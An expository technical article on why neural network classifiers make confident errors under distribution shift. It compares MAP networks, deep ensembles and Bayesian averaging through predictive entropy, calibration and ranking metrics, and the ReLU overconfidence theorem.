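# Confident errors under distribution shift: MAP networks, deep ensembles and Bayesian model averaging

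## Point estimates, ensembles, Bayesian averaging and predictive entropy

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. A confident error is a wrong answer with nearly all of the probability. Such errors are especially harmful because people use the confidence to decide which answers to check by hand. They are a particular concern under distribution shift, where the inputs a classifier receives in use differ from its training data.

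A network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, can only answer with a digit, so any answer it gives for the letter I is wrong. The letter looks like a handwritten 1, and a network that assigns "1" a probability of 0.99 has made a confident error. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, ran this test with a group of networks whose predictions they averaged. The networks agreed most on the letter I, and they also agreed closely on some variants of J. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, later tested digit classifiers built by a range of methods on letters, and most of the methods gave high-confidence predictions.

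Part of the reason lies in the output format. The last layer of the network computes a score $z_k$ for each of the $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The ten digit probabilities always sum to 1, so the network can't assign any probability to "none of these". The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If one digit's score exceeds each of the other nine by 7, that digit gets a probability of 0.992, whether the image shows a numeral, a letter or static.

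### Three ways to predict from the same data

Write $w$ for all the weights of the network, $D$ for the training set, and $p(y\mid x,w)$ for the softmax output that the weights $w$ produce on input $x$. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights that one chooses before looking at the data, usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability that the weights $w$ give to the training labels. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product, which gives the posterior:

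$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D\mid w)=\prod_{n}p(y_n\mid x_n,w)$$

The posterior is high for weights that fit the training labels and that the prior doesn't rule out. A large network has a great many such weight settings, and the three predictors use them differently.

The MAP estimate (for "maximum a posteriori") keeps one setting, the one with the highest posterior density. With a Gaussian prior of variance $v$, taking logarithms gives

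$$\hat w=\arg\max_w\left[\log p(D\mid w)-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2v}\right],\qquad p_{\text{MAP}}(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,\hat w)$$

The penalty on large weights is ordinary weight decay, so training a single network in the usual way gives something close to a MAP estimate. It is rarely the exact MAP estimate, because the posterior has many local maxima and training finds a good point but seldom the highest one. Most people still call the result MAP. For example, *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (Liang, Lukens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for networks whose training was stopped early using a validation set.

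A deep ensemble repeats the training $M$ times and averages the probabilities:

$$p_{\text{ens}}(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend $M=5$ networks as a default. Each network trains on the whole training set, and the networks differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of the examples. Bagging, an older method, trains each model on its own resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and bagging made their results worse. Their method also includes optional training on slightly perturbed inputs, a step that later users of the term "deep ensemble" often leave out. The ensemble averages the networks' predicted probabilities, whereas averaging their weights would produce a single network.

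Bayesian model averaging uses every setting of the weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p_{\text{BMA}}(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}p(y\mid x,w_j),\quad w_j\sim p(w\mid D)$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic network, so in practice one draws $J$ samples from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and averages their predictions. This average has the same form as the ensemble formula, but the weights of ensemble members are the end points of separate optimisation runs, while posterior samples should fall in each region of weight space with the probability the posterior assigns to it. Researchers dispute whether this difference makes ensembles non-Bayesian.

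Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe the MAP estimate as a Bayesian model average with the posterior concentrated at a single point. If the posterior has one sharp peak, or if all the plausible weights give the same prediction at $x$, the full average and the single network's prediction are nearly equal. If the data leave many weight settings plausible and their predictions differ at $x$, the single network's prediction reflects only one setting and leaves out the disagreement. Wilson and Izmailov regard this as the fundamental reason for overconfidence in modern networks. They add that the highest point of the posterior needn't be typical of it, because in a space with millions of dimensions, broad regions of fairly good weights can hold far more total probability than a narrow peak.

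None of these methods guarantees good behaviour on shifted inputs. Bayesian averaging is optimal relative to its prior and model, so if those are wrong about unfamiliar inputs, the exact integral is wrong too. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warned in 2016 that even exact averaging might fail under a change of domain.

### What can shift

Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of inputs and $p(y\mid x)$ the rule that links an input to its label. Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Ovadia and colleagues produced this shift by rotating and sliding MNIST digits, and by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths, to photographs. Each shifted input still has a correct label, and the classifier may well predict it, since a slightly blurred cat is still recognisably a cat. The classifier's uncertainty should grow as its accuracy falls, so becoming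 unsure at the first trace of blur would also be a mistake.

A novel-class input belongs to none of the $K$ classes. The letters were one example. Ovadia and colleagues tested another by giving photographs of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Every answer on such inputs is wrong, so methods can be compared only by how much uncertainty they assign to their answers. Papers often use "out-of-distribution" for both novel-class inputs and degraded images of known classes, which is unfortunate because a method can do well on blurred cats and badly on house numbers.

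The labelling rule can also change while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Suppose the users of a spam filter decide that newsletters now count as spam. The same messages arrive in the same proportions, but the filter now misclassifies many of them. Researchers on data streams call this real drift or concept drift, and no method that has only the old training data can flag it. Once training is over, any uncertainty score is a function of the input, $s(x)$, whether it comes from a MAP estimate, an ensemble or an exact posterior. If $p(x)$ hasn't changed, the distribution of $s(x)$ hasn't changed either, so the scores can't distinguish the new period from the old one.

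Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, a preprint mainly about ranking stocks, pools predicted-error scores over 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and measures how well the pooled score detects a shift, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.955 for corrupted images and exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed. The second result was guaranteed, since identical images must produce identical scores, but it shows that the pooled score cannot detect a change in the labels alone. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports the same limitation in monitors of risk decisions, where no indicator moved at all under a pure change of rule.

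Detecting a change in the rule requires more information. Fresh labels reveal the change at once. If the inputs change along with the rule, a monitor can detect the change in the inputs. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a subtler case, in which the rule changes gradually and the inputs pass through different intermediate stages before returning to their old distribution. Someone who observes the whole sequence may be able to follow the drift without labels. For a classifier with frozen weights and no new labels, though, uncertainty can help only with covariate shift and novel-class inputs.

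### Predictive entropy and its two parts

The usual measure of that uncertainty, as Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, confirm in their survey of the alternatives, is the Shannon entropy of the final probabilities:

$$H[p]=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k$$

Predictive entropy computed with natural logarithms is in nats. Some papers use base 2 and report bits; one bit is about 0.69 nats. Predictive entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\ln K$ when all $K$ classes are equally probable, which is about 2.30 nats for ten digit classes. A confident error is a wrong answer with predictive entropy near 0. How near is a matter of choice, so researchers often plot a histogram of the entropies instead of choosing a cut-off.

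For an ensemble or a Bayesian average the order of operations matters: average the probabilities first, then take the entropy. Call the average $\bar p$ and the members' predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$. Then

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{predictive entropy}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}H[p_m]}_{\text{average member entropy}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{epistemic entropy}}$$

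Here $\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)=\sum_k p_{m,k}\ln(p_{m,k}/\bar p_k)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The identity follows from splitting the logarithm in each divergence, which gives two terms. The first is minus the member's entropy, and the second averages to $H[\bar p]$ over the members.

Epistemic entropy therefore measures how much the members disagree. In the Bayesian version, the average is taken over the posterior instead of the members, and epistemic entropy is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the weights from being told the label. It can't be negative, so an averaged prediction is never more certain than its members are on average. A MAP estimate has only one member, so its epistemic entropy is 0 on every input, including unfamiliar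 ones.

An example with three classes and five models shows how disagreement between models raises predictive entropy. If all five models give (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the average is the same vector, the predictive entropy is about 0.11 nats, and the epistemic entropy is 0. If three models give (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and two give (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), each model is as confident as before, but the average is (0.592, 0.398, 0.010). Predictive entropy rises to about 0.72 nats, of which about 0.61 is epistemic. The maximum predictive entropy for three classes is $\ln 3$, about 1.10 nats.

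| Five models | Average prediction | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Epistemic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All put 0.98 on class 1 | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Three put 0.98 on class 1, two on class 2 | (0.592, 0.398, 0.010) | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| All give the mixed vector | (0.592, 0.398, 0.010) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

The bottom two rows have the same averaged prediction, although the individual models' predictions conflict in one row and are all uncertain in the other. You can't distinguish these cases from the final probabilities alone.

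Suppose the true class is 2. When all five models agree on class 1, the result is a confident error, and the four extra networks haven't helped. When the models disagree, the average still wrongly predicts class 1, but it is no longer confident, so a rule that sends high-entropy inputs to a human would probably catch the error. Lowering confidence in wrong predictions is most of what averaging can do about confident errors, and it works only when the models disagree.

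Many papers also interpret the average member entropy as noise in the data ("aleatoric uncertainty") and the disagreement as uncertainty about which model is right ("epistemic uncertainty"). Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the equation but reject this interpretation. The average member entropy is calculated from the models' predictions, so where those predictions are wrong, it is also an unreliable measure of the noise and can be either too high or too low. For example, if every network gives the letter I almost all its probability as a "1", both terms are close to zero, which on the usual interpretation would mean that the input has no noise and there is nothing left to learn.

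Wimmer and colleagues also object that the disagreement term isn't largest when ignorance is greatest. With two classes, complete ignorance is often represented by spreading the models' probabilities for the first class evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a disagreement term of about 0.19 nats. If half the models give exactly 0 and the other half exactly 1, the term reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats, even though only two values of the probability are still considered possible.

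Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat the two terms in the decomposition of predictive entropy as estimates. One estimates the entropy that would remain after unlimited further data, and the other estimates the entropy that such data would remove. They show that both estimates can be badly wrong when data are limited. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) partly defends the decomposition by proving that, for predictors that satisfy a strong form of calibration, the average member entropy matches the true noise averaged over groups of inputs. But calibration is relative to a distribution of inputs, so the proof gives little assurance once that distribution has shifted. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) decomposes variance instead of entropy.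 Schweighofer and colleagues compared a family of entropy-based measures and found that the best one depended on the task and on how they had sampled the models.

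## How entropy histograms reveal confident errors

Predictive entropy gives one number per input, so it is easy to plot for a whole test set. The usual plot is a histogram, which takes four steps to make:

1. Run every test input through the classifier and keep the final probabilities. For a deep ensemble or a Bayesian average, these are the averaged probabilities.
2. Compute the entropy of each set of probabilities, which lies between 0 and $\ln K$.
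3. Cut that range into bins, for instance 0.1 nats wide.
4. Sort the inputs into groups and plot, for each group, the fraction of its inputs that falls in each bin.

The fourth step matters most. In-distribution inputs and shifted inputs of known classes each split into two groups, those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. Novel-class inputs have no correct label among the known classes, so they form a single group of wrong answers. Fractions work better than raw counts because the groups differ so much in size. A digit classifier with 98% accuracy makes 200 errors on 10,000 test images, and in raw counts those errors would be almost invisible next to the 9,800 correct answers.

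Correct answers on in-distribution inputs should cluster near zero entropy, and wrong answers should have higher entropy. With bins of 0.1 nats, an input falls in the lowest bin only if its top class has a probability of about 0.98 or more, so a tall lowest bar in a histogram of wrong answers means many confident errors. If 30% of the wrong answers on shifted inputs fall in that bin, someone who trusts every answer in it will miss 30% of the errors on those inputs.

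*Incorporating Crowdsourced Annotator Distributions into Ensemble Modeling to Improve Classification Trustworthiness* (2022) gives an example from classifiers that read letters on ancient Greek papyri. For correctly classified images, the lowest-entropy bin was by far the fullest. Most misclassified images tended to fall in the tail, although one model had about as many errors in its lowest bin as in its fourth. Entropy was a useful warning sign for these models, but anyone who trusted every prediction in the lowest bin would still have accepted some misread letters.

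The whole histogram should move to the right as accuracy falls under shift, but it doesn't always. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) measured the entropy of three image classifiers on distorted photographs, and ResNet-152's entropy fell as a low-pass filter removed more of the fine detail.

### The original deep ensemble experiments

The 2016 preprint that introduced deep ensembles made these histograms a common test. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained a small network, with three hidden layers of 200 units, on the MNIST digits and plotted its predictive entropy separately for the MNIST test digits and for NotMNIST, a set of letter images of the same size. They had no true probabilities for the letters, but argued that a good classifier's predictions should be closer to uniform on the letters than on the digits.

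The comparison method was Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of a network at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching them off at test time, runs each input through the network many times and averages the results. Some researchers interpret this as an approximation to Bayesian averaging. It needs only one trained network, so it takes much less compute to train than an ensemble.

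Both methods had low entropy on the digits. On the letters, entropy rose much faster with the number of networks $M$ in the ensemble than with the number of runs in Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout's histogram still had a peak near zero, so for some letters it gave nearly all the probability to a single digit. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found the same difference when they trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and tested on CIFAR-10.

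Their third test used ImageNet, a large collection of categorized photographs. They trained only on the dog categories and used the rest as novel-class inputs, which is harder because the known and unknown pictures come from the same collection. They plotted the entropy and the highest class probability, and the uncertainty estimates for non-dog pictures improved as they added networks. They did not run Monte Carlo dropout on ImageNet because of limited computing power, so the evidence that ensembles beat it on novel classes comes only from the two sets of small images.

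The preprint also plotted accuracy against a confidence threshold $\tau$, counting only inputs whose top probability was at least $\tau$. The curve should rise, since answers held with 90% confidence ought to be right more often than answers held with 80%. The test set mixed digits and letters, and every letter counted as an error, so the accuracy at $\tau=0$ could not exceed the share of digits. A method's accuracy improves from there only if its confidence on letters is low. The accuracy of Monte Carlo dropout stayed low even at high thresholds, while deep ensembles did much better.

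Researchers have since drawn the same histograms for networks sampled from a posterior. Ovadia and colleagues drew them for text classifiers, with separate curves for shifted and unrelated text.

### From histogram to decision

In practice, people use the histogram to choose an entropy threshold, then accept answers below it and send the other inputs to a person. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 nats and there are ten classes. An answer with probability 0.91, and 0.01 on each other class, is right at the threshold, and so is an answer with probability 0.80 when one other class has the remaining 0.20. Entropy and confidence rank inputs slightly differently because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread.

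Take an invented test of 1,000 shifted inputs. Two models both classify 600 of them rightly and 400 wrongly, so their accuracy is the same. Applying the threshold gives these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 450 | 300 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 200 | 40 |
| Right answers sent to a person | 150 | 300 |
| Wrong answers sent to a person | 200 | 360 |
| Coverage (share of inputs accepted) | 65% | 34% |
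| Errors among accepted answers | 31% | 12% |

In the histograms, half of model A's wrong answers fall below the threshold, compared with a tenth of model B's. Model B lets through 160 fewer errors, but a person has to check 660 inputs instead of 350. That is about two extra checks for each error avoided, which is a small amount of work for tumour scans but probably too much for sorting holiday photographs.

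Model B may be no better than model A at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If model A's threshold were lowered until it too accepted only 340 inputs, and 40 of those were wrong, the two models would perform identically at that coverage and the original difference would come only from the scale of their entropies. The table is consistent with this, since a single ranking could have 300 right and 40 wrong answers in its first 340 places, and 150 right and 160 wrong in the next 310.

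### What histograms leave out

The formula for entropy doesn't contain the true label. Swapping a digit classifier's outputs for "3" and "8" would sharply lower its accuracy on those digits but leave the entropy of every prediction unchanged. Entropy is therefore not a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

A model can therefore look good on shifted data by being uncertain about everything. A classifier that gives every class the same probability has maximum entropy on every letter and every blurred photograph, so it makes no confident errors, but it is useless. Readers can see this only if the in-distribution histogram is shown too, because even the classifier's correct predictions have maximum entropy there.

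Pooling all the shifted inputs into one group, as many papers do in their plots, is a more serious problem and easy to overlook. Model A would then have 65% of its inputs below the threshold. A third model that accepted 600 right answers and 50 wrong ones would also have 65% there, but only 8% of its accepted answers would be errors, compared with 31% of model A's. Pooling is harmless for novel-class inputs, but for blurred or rotated images of known classes, the low-entropy part of the histogram may consist of correct predictions, confident errors or any mixture of the two.

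### Measures of calibration

Several numerical measures bring the labels back in. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, define it by sorting the $N$ test predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ according to their confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

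Here $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of right answers in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average top probability. Comparing them shows whether accuracy matches high confidence, which a pooled histogram can't. But the absolute value discards the direction of the error, so an ECE of 0.2 may come from an overconfident or an underconfident model.

The signed calibration error removes the absolute value:

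$$\mathrm{sECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)$$

A negative value means that the model is mostly overconfident, but errors of opposite sign can cancel. If half the predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.75, and the other half have a confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.80, the ECE is 0.2 and the signed version is 0. The signed version equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, regardless of how the predictions are binned.

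*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns about this cancellation and suggests using the signed measure alongside ECE. Seligmann and colleagues report both, but found that cancellation was rarely a problem in their experiments, because most models were either overconfident on nearly all their predictions or underconfident on nearly all of them. A year before their work, *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) defined the same signed measure and found negative values for convolutional networks, an older family of image classifiers. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the cancellation by separately estimating the overconfident and underconfident parts, which add up to the total calibration error.

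ECE also has a weakness that matters particularly for confident errors. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that constant uniform predictions minimise it. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the uniform classifier's confidence and accuracy are both 0.1, so its ECE is 0.

A well-calibrated model can still be confident in its errors. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) defines overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong answers, and underconfidence as the average uncertainty (one minus the confidence) on right ones. Under perfect calibration, overconfidence divided by underconfidence equals the odds of being right. A perfectly calibrated model with 60% accuracy has odds of 1.5, so if its average uncertainty on right answers is 0.30, its average confidence on wrong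 answers must be 0.45. A second model with the same accuracy and equally good calibration could have an average uncertainty of 0.20 on right answers and an average confidence of only 0.30 on wrong ones.

### Scores for each prediction

Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, so in expectation neither can be improved by reporting anything except the true probabilities. For a test set with true labels $y_n$ they are

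$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p(y_n\mid x_n),\qquad \mathrm{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\mathbf 1[y_n=k]-p(k\mid x_n)\bigr)^2$$

where $\mathbf 1[y_n=k]$ is 1 if $k$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both.

NLL penalizes confident errors heavily. A wrong answer that gives the true class a probability of 0.4 has an NLL of 0.92 nats, and one that gives it 0.001 has an NLL of 6.91 nats. A right answer with a probability of 0.99 has an NLL of only 0.01 nats, so one error at 0.001 adds as much to the total as nearly 700 of these right answers. The uniform classifier, which had a perfect ECE, has an NLL of 2.30 nats on every ten-class input. The Brier score penalizes confident errors less because no single prediction can score above $2/K$. Reducing the true class's probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the NLL for that input but hardly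 changes its Brier score. NLL is therefore more sensitive to confident errors than the Brier score, but a few extreme predictions can also dominate it more easily.

Both scores need a true class from the model's list, so neither can be computed on novel-class inputs. They also depend on both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues went from one network to ten on ordinary ImageNet test images, NLL fell from 0.959 to 0.789 and the error rate fell from 22.2% to 18.7%. You can't tell from the NLL alone how much of the gain came from better uncertainty estimates. Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy.

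Ashukha and colleagues identified a further problem in the scale of the softmax. Dividing all the scores $z_k$ by a temperature $T$ before the softmax makes the probabilities flatter if $T$ is above 1 and sharper if it is below 1, without changing the predicted class. The default of $T=1$ is often a poor choice, and comparing methods at poor temperatures can put them in almost any order. They therefore tuned $T$ for every method before comparing log-likelihoods, and the differences between several approximate Bayesian methods and ordinary networks became much smaller. Their tests were all in-distribution, and a temperature tuned on familiar data may be wrong for shifted data.

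### Measures of ranking

The remaining question from the threshold example is whether wrong answers rank above right ones in entropy, whatever the scale. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(H_{\text{wrong}}>H_{\text{right}})+\tfrac12P(H_{\text{wrong}}=H_{\text{right}})$$

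A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The same formula measures how well uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs when novel-class or shifted inputs replace the wrong answers and in-distribution inputs replace the right ones. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) reports values below 0.5 for an ensemble of language models trained on science and mathematics questions, which means that questions from the ensemble's own subject tended to receive higher uncertainty than unfamiliar ones.

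Models with the same AUROC can differ in ECE. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) simulated two models that gave the same answers, but shifted the second model's confidences. The shift kept the confidences in the same order, so the AUROC was identical, but only the first model was perfectly calibrated. An accurate model can also rank its errors poorly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), the most accurate of four baseline methods had an accuracy of 0.767, but its entropy separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.584.

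Comparing two models by their AUROC for detecting errors is risky. Ashukha and colleagues object that each model makes different mistakes, so each AUROC describes a different detection problem. A more accurate model may have only the hardest errors left and so score worse. The objection doesn't apply to detecting novel-class inputs, where the two groups of inputs are the same for every model. For errors, Ashukha and colleagues prefer accuracy–rejection curves, which discard a fixed number of the most uncertain inputs instead of everything below a fixed confidence. This also fixes a problem with the accuracy-versus-confidence curves of 2016, where the same $\tau$ may leave very different numbers of inputs for two models.

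The choice of measure can decide which method ranks best. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet and found a correlation of only 0.09 between their performance on AUROC for errors and on ECE.

### Predictive or epistemic entropy?

An ensemble provides two scores for finding errors, the predictive entropy and its epistemic part, which measures disagreement between members. Errors can come from ambiguous inputs as well as from uncertainty about the model, which favours predictive entropy. Suppose every member gives a smudged digit probability 0.55 of being a "4" and 0.45 of being a "9", and those probabilities are correct. The answer "4" will be wrong 45% of the time, but the epistemic entropy is 0 because all members agree. The predictive entropy is 0.69 nats, high enough to send the input to a person.

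*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that predictive entropy is high both for ambiguous familiar inputs and for unfamiliar ones, such as images from novel classes. It therefore separates the two poorly when the training data contain many ambiguous images. Standard benchmarks contain few, which may be why predictive entropy has often done well on them.

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) compared how well predictive and epistemic entropy detect unfamiliar images, using ensembles of 100 networks. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and LSUN, a set of scene photographs, as the unfamiliar images, the two scores did almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.945 for predictive and 0.944 for epistemic entropy. With CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, epistemic entropy was clearly better, at 0.884 against 0.824. These figures are for unfamiliar inputs, so they don't show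 that epistemic entropy is better at detecting errors on familiar classes.

The two scores often carry much the same information. Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between average member entropy and epistemic entropy for all twelve methods they could test this way on ImageNet. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that average member entropy varied much more across inputs than disagreement, so it largely determined an ensemble's predictive entropy. Disagreement added useful information on one of the paper's three unfamiliar datasets and made detection worse on the other two.

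Ensembling may not improve the ranking of errors much. On unshifted ImageNet images, most methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested came within 0.014 of a single network's AUROC for errors. When they corrupted the images, this AUROC stayed almost constant while accuracy fell below 25%. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy, so its stability on ImageNet may depend on the breadth of that dataset's training data.

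More elaborate scores have not reliably beaten the plain softmax output either. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, scored predictions by whether they survived small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation. On clean data, this score detected errors less well than the top probability in every family of models, and for one group of convolutional networks it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. It helped on images corrupted by noise, where confidence was misleading, but the gain didn't carry over to kinds of shift that the combined score had not been fitted on. On retinal scans, many wrong predictions survived all the small changes.

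## Theory: why a single network grows confident away from its data

A confident error requires a large gap between the logit of a wrong class (its score $z_k$) and the logits of the other classes. Ordinary training widens the gaps between logits on the training data, and these gaps can grow further when common networks extrapolate beyond that data.

### How training enlarges the logits

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is the NLL of the training labels. Take two classes with labels $y_n=\pm1$ and a linear classifier that gives class $+1$ the probability $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$. Its training loss is

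$$L(w)=\sum_{n}\ln\left(1+e^{-y_n\,w\cdot x_n}\right)$$

The margin of example $n$ is $y_n\,w\cdot x_n$, which is positive when the classifier labels that example correctly. The data are separable if some $w$ classifies every example correctly. Doubling such a $w$ leaves the predicted labels unchanged but doubles every margin, which lowers every term of the loss. Doubling it again lowers the loss further, so no finite $w$ minimises the loss.

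Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of $w$ nevertheless converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Convergence is very slow, which helps to explain why continued training can improve a classifier after it makes no training errors, even while its loss on held-out data rises. A longer $w$ would produce such a rise. For example, doubling $w$ raises the loss on a held-out example with a margin of −2 from 2.13 to 4.02 nats. Lengthening $w$ without rotating it changes the classifier's confidence but not its answers, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, late in training, the optimiser mostly lengthens $w$ while slowly rotating it.

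Large networks often fit their training sets perfectly, so the same pressure applies to them. *Position* (2026), an essay on machine learning research, cites Lyu and Li's extension of the theory to homogeneous deep networks, in which scaling all the weights by a factor scales the output by a power of that factor. Lyu and Li also found that margins, adjusted for the size of the weights, kept growing on MNIST and CIFAR.

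With weight decay, the loss has its minimum at a finite weight. Suppose that all $N$ training examples have $y_nx_n=1$, so that each has margin $w$, and that the prior variance is 1. The MAP estimate minimises $N\ln(1+e^{-w})+w^2/2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $w(1+e^{w})=N$. With 1,000 examples $w$ is about 5.2, and with 100,000 it is about 9.3, because the penalty stays the same while the data term grows. The penalty limits only the slope, so confidence still rises with $x$. With 1,000 examples, it is 0.995 at $x=1$ and within about $1.5\times10^{-7}$ of 1 at $x=3$.

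In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used weight decay in all their networks to make the ordinary ones a strong baseline. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network still had an average confidence of 0.80 on images of house numbers and 0.83 on noise, compared with 0.95 on its own test set.

### The ReLU overconfidence theorem

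The main result of Hein and colleagues concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes $\max(0,t)$, so it either passes its input on unchanged, in which case it is "on", or outputs zero. If you fix which units are on, each layer is a linear map plus a constant, and so is the whole network. Each on/off pattern applies in its own convex, flat-sided region of the input space, and there are finitely many patterns. The network is therefore piecewise affine, with finitely many regions.

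Now take an input $x$ and scale it by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a ray from the origin. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back to it. With only finitely many regions available, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logits are

$$z_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,u_k\cdot x+b_k$$

where $u_k$ and $b_k$ no longer change. If class $k$ has the largest value of $u_k\cdot x$, its probability is

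$$p_k(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k}\exp\left[-\alpha\,(u_k-u_l)\cdot x+b_l-b_k\right]}$$

Every exponent in the sum decreases without bound as $\alpha$ grows, so the probability tends to 1. This fails only if two classes tie for the largest slope. If no region has two identical vectors $u_k$, ties occur only on a set of inputs with zero volume, so the theorem covers "almost every" input.

The theorem thus requires piecewise affine units, a linear output layer, distinct vectors $u_k$ and inputs that can grow without limit. It allows convolutions, skip connections and average or max pooling. The condition on $u_k$ fails where the network's output is constant, for example where every unit in a layer is off. Hein and colleagues consider it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating the condition in all of its outer regions. The proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained,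 so more data or a different loss can't remove the effect. Temperature scaling can't remove it either, because dividing the logits by $T$ only divides the slopes by $T$.

Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images because their pixel values fell outside the allowed range.

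Some real inputs, such as time, do grow without limit. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and its date. They extend the theorem to cases where only some inputs grow. The scan's contribution to each first-layer unit stays fixed as the date advances, so it acts as part of that unit's constant term. The model then behaves as an ordinary ReLU network with time as its only input, and its confidence tends to 1 as before.

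The theorem doesn't directly cover smooth alternatives to the ReLU, such as the GELU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports measurements of a GELU network whose output diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU is nearly linear in one direction and levels off near zero in the other.

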